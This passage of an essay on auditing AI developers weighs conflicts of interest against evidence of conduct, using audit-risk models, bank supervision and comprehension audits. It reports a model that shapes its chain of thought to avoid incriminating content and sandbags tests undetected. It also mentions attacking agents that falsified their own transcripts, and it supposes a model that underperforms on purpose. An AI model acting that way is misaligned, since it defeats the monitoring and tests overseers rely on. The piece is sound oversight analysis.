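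Ouchi concludes that an organisation can tolerate people with conflicting goals if it can evaluate their performance precisely. Otherwise, their goals must hardly conflict. He adds that growth, staff turnover and specialisation erode shared goals. An AI developer has most of these problems at once, because it is growing fast, nobody knows which training steps guarantee a safe model, and the worst results are too rare to measure.

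Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, ask a similar question about governments. A regulator can require a particular technology, which works if firms are alike and change slowly. It can require a particular result, such as a limit on emissions, if the result is easy to measure. If firms differ and results are hard to measure, the regulator can require each firm to analyse its own hazards and plan how to manage them. US food regulators did this because inspectors can't see or smell most dangerous bacteria. Each processor has to identify the points where food could become contaminated, set a limit for each point, monitor it and keep records. Illinois's requirement that AI developers write and follow their own safety frameworks is much the same kind of regulation.

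### Do incentives deserve more weight?

These two works suggest a reason to examine a company's structure. If an auditor can't verify what the company did, the auditor should give more weight to whether it had an incentive to act properly. Ownership, pay and reporting lines are evidence of those incentives, and they are often easier to check than conduct.

Neither work goes quite that far. The laboratory Ouchi describes selects its scientists carefully and relies on their years of professional training, rather than inferring their honesty from their pay. A safety researcher with a large shareholding may also belong to a profession that values reporting bad results, which a share register wouldn't show.

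Coglianese and Lazer give even less support to using incentives as a substitute for checking. They argue that a regulator can leave firms alone only where private and public interests coincide. Massachusetts required firms to plan cuts in their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects anyway. Where interests diverge, the regulator has to be able to check the planning, the implementation or both. A regulator can therefore use incentives to decide where to check.

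The early years of the food rules show how badly this can go when inspectors check too little. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors once a year. In about half of these inspections, the product line the inspector chose wasn't running, so the inspector could only read paperwork. After three years, most processors' plans still didn't comply. Coglianese and Lazer also note that firms can most easily hide the hazards that only they know about.

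Strict enforcement can even discourage a firm from looking for hazards, as one of their numerical examples shows. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to make it at a cost of $2 million. The study's average value to the firm falls to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not run it. A developer that must delay a release if it finds a dangerous ability has a similar reason not to search thoroughly. An auditor should therefore ask which tests the staff considered and decided not to run.

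### How opacity damages each kind of evidence

Model opacity most directly affects tests of the model. Developers rely heavily on monitoring the reasoning in a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) disclosed that Astra's reasoning was a weaker guide than the previous model's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

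OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra is better aligned overall than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of internal coding work. Both claims may be right, but a drop in flags is less reassuring when the model has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditing methods must go beyond the chain of thought. The company deserves some credit for publishing an unwelcome finding about its main product on the day of release.

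A company's decisions can make its models more opaque. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a model's internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since rivals might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. An auditor who can't read such a model can still examine the decision to build it, which is conduct and should have left memos and minutes. The auditor can ask whether the safety team had a say and what the company expected to lose.

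Evidence about the company also becomes less reliable. Suppose the invented developer described earlier runs all forty of its break-in tests and publishes the true score, but the model deliberately underperformed. An audit of conduct would find nothing wrong. A fully independent safety committee would be protected from pressure, but it would still approve the release because it would see the same misleading score.

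A company's opacity weakens evidence about its conduct more than evidence about its conflicts of interest. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out that only the companies hold their usage logs, safety incident reports and internal test results. Without these, they consider it nearly impossible for outsiders to verify safety claims. They also argue that companies have commercial reasons not to study or publicise harm from their products. Only 4% of the papers they examined from five large AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use. But the figure for six leading universities was just 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, and academics may lack the data.

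Even an auditor with complete access to a company's records can learn from them only what the company chose to measure. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues gave the example of Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without exposing users' identities. By their account, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not businesses that connected to the model through their own software, so an auditor could have learned nothing about those businesses from Clio's reports.

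Structure is harder to disguise than conduct, but parts of it are also hidden. A trust agreement may contain exceptions that a public summary leaves out. An investor or supplier may have a side letter, a private agreement that adds to the main contract. Suppose the invented developer's computing supplier has a side letter that lets it raise prices if the next model isn't on sale by June. The supplier has no votes and doesn't appear in the charter, yet everyone who knows about the letter has a reason to want the model released by then. The auditor should ask the heads of finance and legal affairs to confirm in writing that they have disclosed all such agreements, then check their answers against the company's payments.

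Ouchi helps to explain why an auditor can miss informal power. A newcomer can read an organisation's accounts straight away, while a new US senator may need years to learn the Senate's traditions. He also describes eager young managers who see no controls and install formal ones that clash with the informal controls already working. An auditor could make the same mistake at a laboratory with few written procedures, where one respected researcher's objection has always been enough to stop a launch, a real safeguard that the company will lose when she leaves.

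### When the developer doesn't understand its own work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) considers the possibility that nobody inside an AI company knows what happened there, a problem for auditors that goes beyond secrecy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

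These are only individual remarks, so Bodkin and colleagues also analysed public code from 224 organisations. They counted human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code in early 2024 and in the second quarter of 2026. The rate fell to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before.

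This is suggestive but far from conclusive. Reviewers might comment less because the code is cleaner, and public projects differ from private laboratories. But regular contributors were also submitting more code, with a median increase of 183%, so reviewers probably did not read all of it as carefully as before.

An auditor can learn little from a sign-off by staff who don't understand their own work. Suppose an AI agent wrote the software that runs the invented developer's break-in tests. The logs show forty completed tests, but nobody on the team can explain how the software decides that a break-in has succeeded. It might count a break-in only when the model announces one. The logs would then be accurate about which tests ran but almost useless to the auditor, because they would miss any break-in the model didn't announce. Taking away the head of safety's shares wouldn't help, since she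 can't act on a fault nobody has noticed.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the staff's understanding directly. Embedded auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. The team would have to explain, without help from AI, what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Each important part would need at least one person who understood it thoroughly. The team would not have to explain why the finished model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry knows. The meeting would resemble the tough seminars in Ouchi's laboratory, except that an outsider would grade it.

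If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team could show they understood it. After repeated failures, the team's unit would lose its authority to release anything. Teams could appeal, and a failure wouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, which should reduce the temptation to cram or rehearse.

The sampling formula given earlier determines how many audits are needed. If teams would fail on a quarter of their contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

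No leading developer has tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. A developer could keep some projects secret from the auditors, although large training runs need computing power that is hard to hide. The auditors would have to be expert researchers, who are scarce, and they would depend on the developer for access. A team could also pass because it fully understands that its work is unsafe.

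Some researchers expect AI to take over the reviewing as well. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has yet shown this to be safe. Their objection is strong for now, because a reviewing model may share the faults of the model whose work it reviews, and an auditor would then have two opaque systems to assess. If AI reviewers become demonstrably more reliable than people, the case for comprehension audits will weaken.

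### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much weight institutional conflicts of interest deserve when conduct is hard to verify. Suppose 30% of developers seriously breach their safety frameworks in a given year. Severe conflicts of interest exist at 60% of the developers that breach and 30% of those that comply. An audit of conduct finds 90% of breaches and wrongly reports a breach at 5% of compliant developers.

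Among 10,000 imaginary companies, 3,000 breach and 7,000 comply. Of these, 1,800 breaching companies and 2,100 compliant ones have severe conflicts. The audit misses a tenth of the breaches, so 180 of the 1,800 breaching companies get a clean report. It also gives a clean report to 95% of the 2,100 compliant companies, or 1,995. The chance that a company with severe conflicts and a clean report has committed a breach is therefore 180 / (180 + 1,995), or 8.3%.

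That leaves 1,200 breaching and 4,900 compliant companies without severe conflicts. Of these, 120 breaching and 4,655 compliant companies get clean reports, so the chance that a company with a clean report is in breach is 120 / 4,775, or 2.5%.

Now suppose companies are so opaque that audits find only 30% of breaches. At companies with severe conflicts, audits miss 1,260 of the 1,800 breaches, and the chance of a breach after a clean report rises to 1,260 / 3,255, or 38.7%. At companies without severe conflicts, audits miss 840 of the 1,200 breaches, and the chance is 840 / 5,495, or 15.3%.

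| Evidence so far | Chance of a breach with severe conflicts | Chance of a breach without severe conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only, no audit of conduct | 46.2% | 19.7% |
| Clean audit with a 30% detection rate | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Clean audit with a 90% detection rate | 8.3% | 2.5% |

To try other numbers, let *p* be the share of companies that breach, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of breaching and compliant companies that have the structure in question. The chance of a breach after a clean audit is then:

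*p* *a* (1 − *d*) / [*p* *a* (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) *b* (1 − *f*)]

The two types of company differ by about 6 percentage points with the good audit and about 23 with the weak one. The gap is wider with the weak audit only because that audit leaves so much in doubt. The conflicts are equally informative in both cases, since the odds of a breach are 3.5 times as high with severe conflicts as without them in every row of the table. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that incentives deserve more weight when conduct is hard to verify.

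The figure of 3.5 comes entirely from the assumption that severe conflicts are much more common at companies that breach, which nobody has established for AI developers. Nearly every developer profits from releasing models, so suppose that 95% of companies that breach have severe conflicts, and 90% of those that don't. A company with severe conflicts and a clean report from the weak audit would then have a 25.0% chance of a breach, compared with the 24.0% an auditor would estimate by ignoring structure. Structure helps only if the auditor grades conflicts finely enough to tell companies apart.

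Hidden conflicts weaken the evidence further. If side letters and similar arrangements hide a third of the severe conflicts in the original example, some companies that seem to have none will actually have them. The chance of a breach at a company with no visible conflicts and a clean report from the weak audit then rises from 15.3% to 19.1%.

### If conflicts also affect detection

The example assumes that an audit is equally likely to find a breach at both types of company, which is doubtful. A manager who gains from skipping a test also has a reason to keep that decision out of the minutes and to keep the tester away from the auditor. Something similar may happen in medicine, where company-funded trials gave more favourable results than other trials even though their methods passed the standard checks.

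Suppose the detection rate is 90% at companies without severe conflicts but only 60% at companies with them. The audit now misses 720 of the 1,800 breaches at companies with severe conflicts, so the chance of a breach there after a clean report is 720 / 2,715, or 26.5%. At companies without severe conflicts, it is still 2.5%. The odds now differ by a factor of 14, because a severe conflict makes a breach more likely and a clean report less reliable. In this case incentives deserve more weight, and the auditor can't interpret the audit without knowing about them.

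But an auditor who finds the conflicts first can search more thoroughly at the companies that have them. If the extra work raises the detection rate to 95% at companies with severe conflicts, the chance of a breach after a clean report falls to 4.3%, not far above the 2.5% at other companies. Checking share registers may then be worth the time, even though it produces no direct evidence about conduct.

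An auditor may also miss most breaches at a company that has no conflicts of interest and hides nothing, if its staff can't explain their own tests. The right figure may then be closer to 15.3% than to 2.5%, however well the company has arranged its board and pay.

Opacity weakens a report of a breach less than it weakens a clean report. If the weak audit reports a breach at a company with severe conflicts of interest, there is an 83.7% chance that the breach is real, compared with 59.5% at a company without them. The difference comes only from the companies' structure, so an auditor shouldn't use it to settle an accusation against a particular company, which is entitled to an answer based on its own logs.

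### What a good structure can't establish

An auditor can use a company's incentive structure to decide how much of its account to accept without other evidence. If the head of safety's pay depends on a launch, her memo calling a test unnecessary needs support from the logs or from someone with nothing to gain. If her pay and job don't depend on the launch, the auditor might accept the memo for a minor test and spend the time elsewhere.

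An auditor can't establish that a model is safe by examining the company's structure. In the example, almost a fifth of the companies without severe conflicts had still committed a breach. Nor can the auditor learn from a charter whether a model can break into a computer network. To find that out, someone has to test the model with methods that don't depend entirely on what it writes about its own reasoning.

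### The case for more access

One could object that an auditor who can't see something should ask to see it rather than guess from incentives. Brundage and colleagues take roughly this position. They want auditors to have access to models' internal workings, training processes, governance records and staff, and to know how the company divides its computing power. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on company premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise what the company can't share directly. Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have standardised access to data from AI systems in use. They think companies will probably need some legal protection before agreeing to this, since the data could expose them to lawsuits.

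The worked example supports this objection. For a company with severe conflicts, raising the detection rate from 30% to 90% cuts the chance of a breach despite a clean report from 38.7% to 8.3%. Removing the conflicts but keeping the weak audit would lower it only to 15.3%, and only if the conflicts had been causing the breaches. A board that can make only one of these reforms should probably choose better access.

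Access has limits too. According to Coglianese and Lazer, US meat inspectors were present at every plant, but they could judge only whether staff followed the safety plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it might take up to five more years to review all the plans. Embedded evaluators at an AI developer could easily have the same problem. Access also can't make a model's written reasoning reliable or give staff an understanding they never had. Brundage and colleagues themselves say that only an audit at their highest assurance level, which isn't yet feasible, could rule out significant deception.

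Auditors will therefore have to rely on some of what companies tell them for years to come, and the companies will decide how much access to grant. An auditor who can't see everything should first ask for the records that matter most to the people with the strongest conflicts. At the invented developer, these are the messages about who shortened the testing period and why. If the company refuses, the auditor can report the refusal as conduct.

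## Combining the evidence and reporting a result

Financial auditors routinely combine evidence about a company's arrangements with evidence about its transactions. They estimate how likely a serious error is and how well the company's own controls would catch it, then decide how much testing to do themselves. An auditor of an AI developer can plan an audit the same way, although the estimates will be rougher.

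### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. PCAOB's *AS 1101* relates it to three other risks. Inherent risk is the likelihood of a serious error before considering the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls won't prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own tests will miss it. Auditors commonly multiply them:

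audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For an AI developer, the "error" might be that staff broke the safety framework in 5% of release-related decisions, such as whether to waive a test or grant early access to a model. Conflicts of interest raise the inherent risk. Control risk depends on how well the company designed its sign-offs and whether staff follow them. Detection risk depends largely on how many decisions the auditor examines.

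Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She puts inherent risk at 0.8, because staff own shares and the company has promised customers a launch date. She has tested the sign-off procedure and thinks it would stop the problem about half the time, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.125. She needs a clean random sample of 41 decisions, by the sampling formula given earlier.

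If she doesn't rely on the sign-off at all, control risk is 1. Detection risk must then be no more than 0.0625, and she needs 55 clean decisions. Relying on the sign-off would reduce the sample by only fourteen decisions, and testing the sign-off properly may take more work than checking those fourteen.

PCAOB's *AS 2315* further divides detection risk between detailed tests and broader checks, such as comparing one set of figures with another. The auditor could compare the developer's computing bills with the number of tests it claims to have run. If that comparison would miss the problem half the time, and control risk is still 0.5, a sample of 28 decisions is enough.

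A 5% audit risk means a 5% chance, estimated before sampling, that the problem exists and the auditor misses it. The chance that a company with a clean report has the problem can be higher. With control risk at 0.5, the auditor starts from a 40% chance of a problem, and a clean sample reduces it to about 8%. If the controls are useless, she starts from 80%, and the larger clean sample still leaves a chance of about 20%. Reducing the chance to 5% would take 50 clean decisions in the first case and 85 in the second. The auditor should therefore publish her starting estimates along with the sample size.

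### How far to trust the inputs

All these inputs are judgements. The PCAOB calls the control risk figures in its worked table "subjective" and warns in the standard that the model leaves out some factors. Nobody knows how often developers with a particular pay scheme break their frameworks, so the auditor could defend an inherent risk of 0.6 or 0.9 as easily as 0.8. The choice makes only a modest difference to the plan. With control risk at 0.5, the auditor would sample 35 decisions for an inherent risk of 0.6 and 43 for 0.9.

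Under PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor has to assume that control risk is at the maximum unless there is enough evidence for a lower figure, and asking staff whether a control works isn't enough. The auditor also can't infer that a control works because other tests found no errors. Similarly, a developer whose models have all been harmless hasn't shown that its head of safety could stop a dangerous one.

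Multiplying the risks can also mislead if the auditor estimates them separately. At the invented developer described earlier, the head of safety's shares give her a reason to accept incomplete tests, and her sign-off is the control that should prevent this. The sign-off might fail 50% of the time on average but 80% of the time when a launch is close. The auditor's sample of 41 decisions would then leave an audit risk of about 8%, not 5%.

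Auditors seem to notice such connections. *Research Summary 2* (Messier and Austen, 2000) describes an experiment in which 124 senior auditors and managers assessed eight cases. Those who rated inherent risk higher also tended to rate control risk higher, which suggests that they didn't treat the two as independent. A companion study by Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler concludes that auditors appear able to assess the risks together. Even so, an auditor can recognise a connection and still misjudge its size, especially in a new field. The model is a sensible way to decide how much to test, but an auditor shouldn't publish its result as the measured probability of a breach.

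### Why auditors test both controls and results

Auditing standards require direct testing even where the formula, taken literally, could let an auditor skip it. If inherent risk were 0.4 and control risk 0.1, for example, their product would be 0.04, already below the 5% target. FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022), the British edition of an international standard, requires auditors to test directly for errors in every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, however low they think the risk is. The PCAOB has an equivalent rule for significant accounts.

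The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, gives two reasons for its rule. An auditor's assessment of risk is a judgement that may miss something, and managers can override even good controls. Both reasons apply to AI developers. Even if a developer has an independent safety committee, the auditor should still check the test logs for a major release, because the chief executive may have bypassed the committee. The auditor needs to define what counts as material, since a safety breach has no obvious equivalent of a monetary threshold. One option is to include every release or internal use of a model whose test results come close to a threshold in the framework.

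The standards also cover cases where direct testing can't provide enough evidence. If a company records its transactions only in a computer system, an auditor who checks one entry against another may just be checking the system against itself. The auditor must then test the controls over the system, such as limits on who can alter an entry. The PCAOB mentions the same difficulty with some accounting estimates that depend on complex models.

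An AI developer's test logs exist only in electronic form, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some entries in their own transcripts. An auditor should find out who or what can edit the logs, then plant a known violation to see whether the system records it. Tests of a model may be inadequate if the model can hide its abilities, so the auditor also needs evidence about how staff trained and monitored it.

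Each kind of evidence can also make up for gaps in the other. Gomez and colleagues rate audits that combine models, surrounding systems and governance as expensive but slow to go out of date, because auditors can sometimes catch a failure in one area through their work in another.

### A dispute about bank management

US bank supervisors have long graded management alongside financial results, but they disagree about how much weight management deserves. Under the CAMELS system, they rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give each bank an overall rating. For decades, supervisors had to give management "special consideration" in that rating, according to Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

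Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its investments and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In a review the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who hadn't fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't made it fix known problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as peer banks had. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, but not on any measure of risk.

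Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The pay scheme and the unresolved findings were warnings about management that supervisors could have acted on earlier. But those supervisors had written 31 findings without getting the bank to deal with the risks that destroyed it, so more scrutiny of its procedures might not have helped.

Since 2025, US regulators have shifted their attention from process towards financial risk. In May 2026, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common standards for US bank supervisors, proposed changes to the CAMELS ratings. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) describes the proposal and related policy moves as a fundamental change in supervision. The proposal would end the special consideration for management. Weak risk management would generally lead to a management rating of 3 or worse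 only if it created a material financial risk, with exceptions for problems such as unreliable reporting and serious lawbreaking. Supervisors would also stop grading management on its response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, supported the shift away from a bank's processes towards risks that materially affect its finances, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026). Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, wanted the proposal to go further. He objected that management ratings had counted faults already reflected in other ratings, such as capital or liquidity.

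*Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (Rossi, 2026) argues that reducing scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future trouble. *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all told the FFIEC that the legal ambiguity of "material financial risk" would cause problems. On 4 December, the FFIEC (2026) announced final revisions that keep the basic structure of CAMELS but focus it on risks that would materially affect a bank's financial condition.

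The case for concentrating on results is weaker for AI developers than for banks. A supervisor can follow a bank's capital and losses every quarter, but no comparable figure shows how close a developer is to a catastrophe, so an auditor who waited for measurable harm would often be too late. Dropping the grade for responsiveness would also be a mistake, because a company's record of fixing known faults is some of the best evidence of how it will handle the next one.

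Gould's objection applies fully to AI. An auditor could turn the twelve missing tests at the invented developer into three faults by reporting them as a breach, then citing them as proof of a weak head of safety and again as proof of a weak board. For each finding about structure, the auditor should give separate evidence and name a dangerous decision that the arrangement could affect. This would also keep trivial paperwork out of the report, which is much of what Hill wants.

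### One grade or two

A single grade is convenient for customers, who may not have time to weigh a dozen findings when deciding whether to use a developer's model. If an auditor gives two grades, the company will probably advertise the better one. An auditor who has spent months inside the company is also better placed than most readers to judge how the evidence fits together.

But averaging the scores for institutional arrangements and conduct hides where the problem lies, which a board most needs to know. On a five-point scale, a company with excellent arrangements and terrible conduct would get the same 3 as one that is mediocre at both. The first company may need to retrain its staff or replace a manager, while the second may need a new release process and a different pay scheme. The weights would also be arbitrary, since nobody has established how strongly institutional arrangements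 affect conduct at AI developers.

When the PCAOB inspects an accounting firm, it looks at the firm's leadership, independence and pay, and separately reviews individual audits in detail, according to National Law Review's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*. It doesn't combine the findings into an overall grade. An auditor of an AI developer should likewise report separate findings on structure and conduct. If a law or contract also requires an overall conclusion, the auditor should judge the developer against the stated criteria and not average the two sets of findings. Illinois's law, for example, will require a conclusion on whether a developer has substantially complied.

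The report should open with its scope and the period it covers, because readers can easily mistake a finding about one release for a finding about the company. Brundage and colleagues also want it to state the level of assurance and explain the reasoning behind each conclusion. They would let auditors publish a summary or redacted version, as long as the board and executives receive the full report.

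### When the company refuses access

An auditor who can't get a record should first look for another source, such as computing bills if the company withholds its test logs. If no other source is good enough, the FRC's standard requires a financial auditor to give either a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. A qualified opinion is favourable except for a named matter. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion, usually because the missing evidence could affect the accounts as a whole.

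An AI auditor can follow the same practice. If the company withholds records of one release, the auditor can still reach a conclusion about the others. If it withholds the list the auditor would sample from, the auditor may be unable to conclude anything useful about the company's decisions in general.

The sentence to avoid is "We found no evidence that staff skipped required tests." It is true even if the auditor saw no logs, and most readers will take it as reassurance. A better version would be:

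> We examined the records of 41 randomly chosen release decisions and found no breach of the safety framework. This result is consistent with breaches in up to about 7% of release decisions. On 3 March the company refused our request for messages between its product and safety teams, citing legal privilege. We therefore draw no conclusion about whether managers pressed safety staff to shorten their tests.

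A refusal to produce records doesn't prove that managers pressured anyone, and the report shouldn't hint that it does. But the company shouldn't get a better result by withholding a record than by producing an unfavourable one. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who can't test a selected item should ordinarily count it as a failure of the control. If the developer can't or won't produce records for 3 of the 41 sampled decisions, the auditor counts three breaches, a rate of about 7%. The sample then no longer supports concluding that the rate is below 5%. This rule is for evaluating the sample, so the report should still describe the three decisions as untested and not accuse staff of breaking the framework.

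### A severe conflict and a clean record

When an auditor finds a severe conflict of interest but no bad decisions, the next step is to check whether anyone faced a hard choice. If every model scored far below every threshold, the head of safety never had to choose between a launch and a delay that would lower the value of her shares, so her record is weak evidence of what she would do. It would be much more reassuring if she had twice delayed a profitable release and the company had accepted her decision.

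The company may reasonably ask why it should change an arrangement that has caused no harm. The answer depends partly on cost. Moving a reporting line or adding a second signature is cheap compared with the damage a dangerous release could do. Restructuring the company's ownership is not, and a good record in several hard cases would be a reason to keep watching the conflict instead. For the invented developer, had its staff run every test, a finding might read:

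> The head of safety receives much of her pay in shares and reports to the head of product. We rate both the likelihood of undue influence and the possible harm as high. We examined all four major releases this year and a random sample of 41 smaller decisions, and found no breach of the safety framework. No model came close to a threshold, so these decisions don't show how she would act under pressure. By 31 March, the board should move her reporting line to the safety committee and replace her future share awards with fixed pay. Until it has done both, someone with no financial interest in the launch should also approve each release.

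### A sound structure and a bad record

If a company with few visible conflicts of interest breaks its framework, the auditor should report the breach as plainly as at any other company. The auditor should then look for the cause, which may be a hidden conflict of interest, a badly written rule, an overworked team or a faulty server. Any recommendation should address that cause, since a more independent board would not fix a technical fault.

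A sound structure is still useful after a failure. A safety committee with real authority and no stake in the launch is more likely to insist on a repair than the managers who caused the problem. The auditor should give the committee that chance and then check what it did. If the invented developer had already fixed its pay and reporting lines but still missed twelve tests, the finding might read:

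> The head of safety receives a fixed salary, reports to the board's safety committee and can stop a release on her own authority. We found no severe conflict of interest among those who approve releases, but the company breached its framework in May when it released a model after running only 28 of the 40 required tests. A server fault had stopped the other 12, and the release committee didn't ask why the results were incomplete. The company should run the missing tests within 14 days and disable the model's access to outside networks until it has the results. The committee should reject any later release application that lacks a full set of tests. We will examine the next release to confirm that the committee follows this rule.

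### Who responds, and by when

Before publication, the company should have a short period, perhaps ten working days, to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this opportunity without undue influence over the conclusions. The auditor should keep a list of every change the company requests and mention in the report any that altered a conclusion. If a danger needs urgent action, the auditor should report it without waiting for this process.

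The contract should then name who answers each finding and set a deadline. The table gives a reasonable starting point.

| Finding | Who responds | Deadline for a response | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious danger in a model already in use | Chief executive and safety committee | 72 hours | New test results that the auditor has checked |
| Broken commitment | Executive in charge of the process | 30 days | Records from the next release |
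| Severe conflict of interest | Directors who don't share the conflict | 90 days | Signed changes to pay, duties or reporting lines |
| Refused access | Board safety committee | 30 days | The missing records, or a published reason for withholding them |

People shouldn't decide how the company responds to a finding about their own interests. At OpenAI, a finding about the overlap between the two boards should go to the directors who can vote only at the Foundation. At Anthropic, a finding about the founders' voting power should go to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, even though they may not be able to change that voting power.

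The auditor also has to make sure that findings reach the directors. The PCAOB sends its inspection findings to the accounting firm, and National Law Review notes that no rule requires anyone to pass them to the audited company's board. Directors may never learn that inspectors found fault with their company's audit unless they ask. An AI developer's board could also miss findings if the auditor reports only to the managers who arranged the work.

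Deadlines work better if missing one has a consequence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the PCAOB can publish its criticisms of an accounting firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. An AI auditor's contract could use the same incentive for minor weaknesses. This would work poorly for serious dangers, because the model's users would go a year without knowing about them.

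Auditors shouldn't close a finding just because the developer promises to fix the problem. The FRC allows financial auditors to rely on earlier tests of some unchanged controls for up to two further audits, but they must retest controls over significant risks every year if they plan to rely on them. The stricter rule should apply to an AI developer's release controls, because the models and the staff who test them change so quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse when one of them stops being true. For the invented developer, the conclusion about release decisions might lapse when the company replaces its head of safety, rewrites its framework or gives a model a new way to act outside the company.
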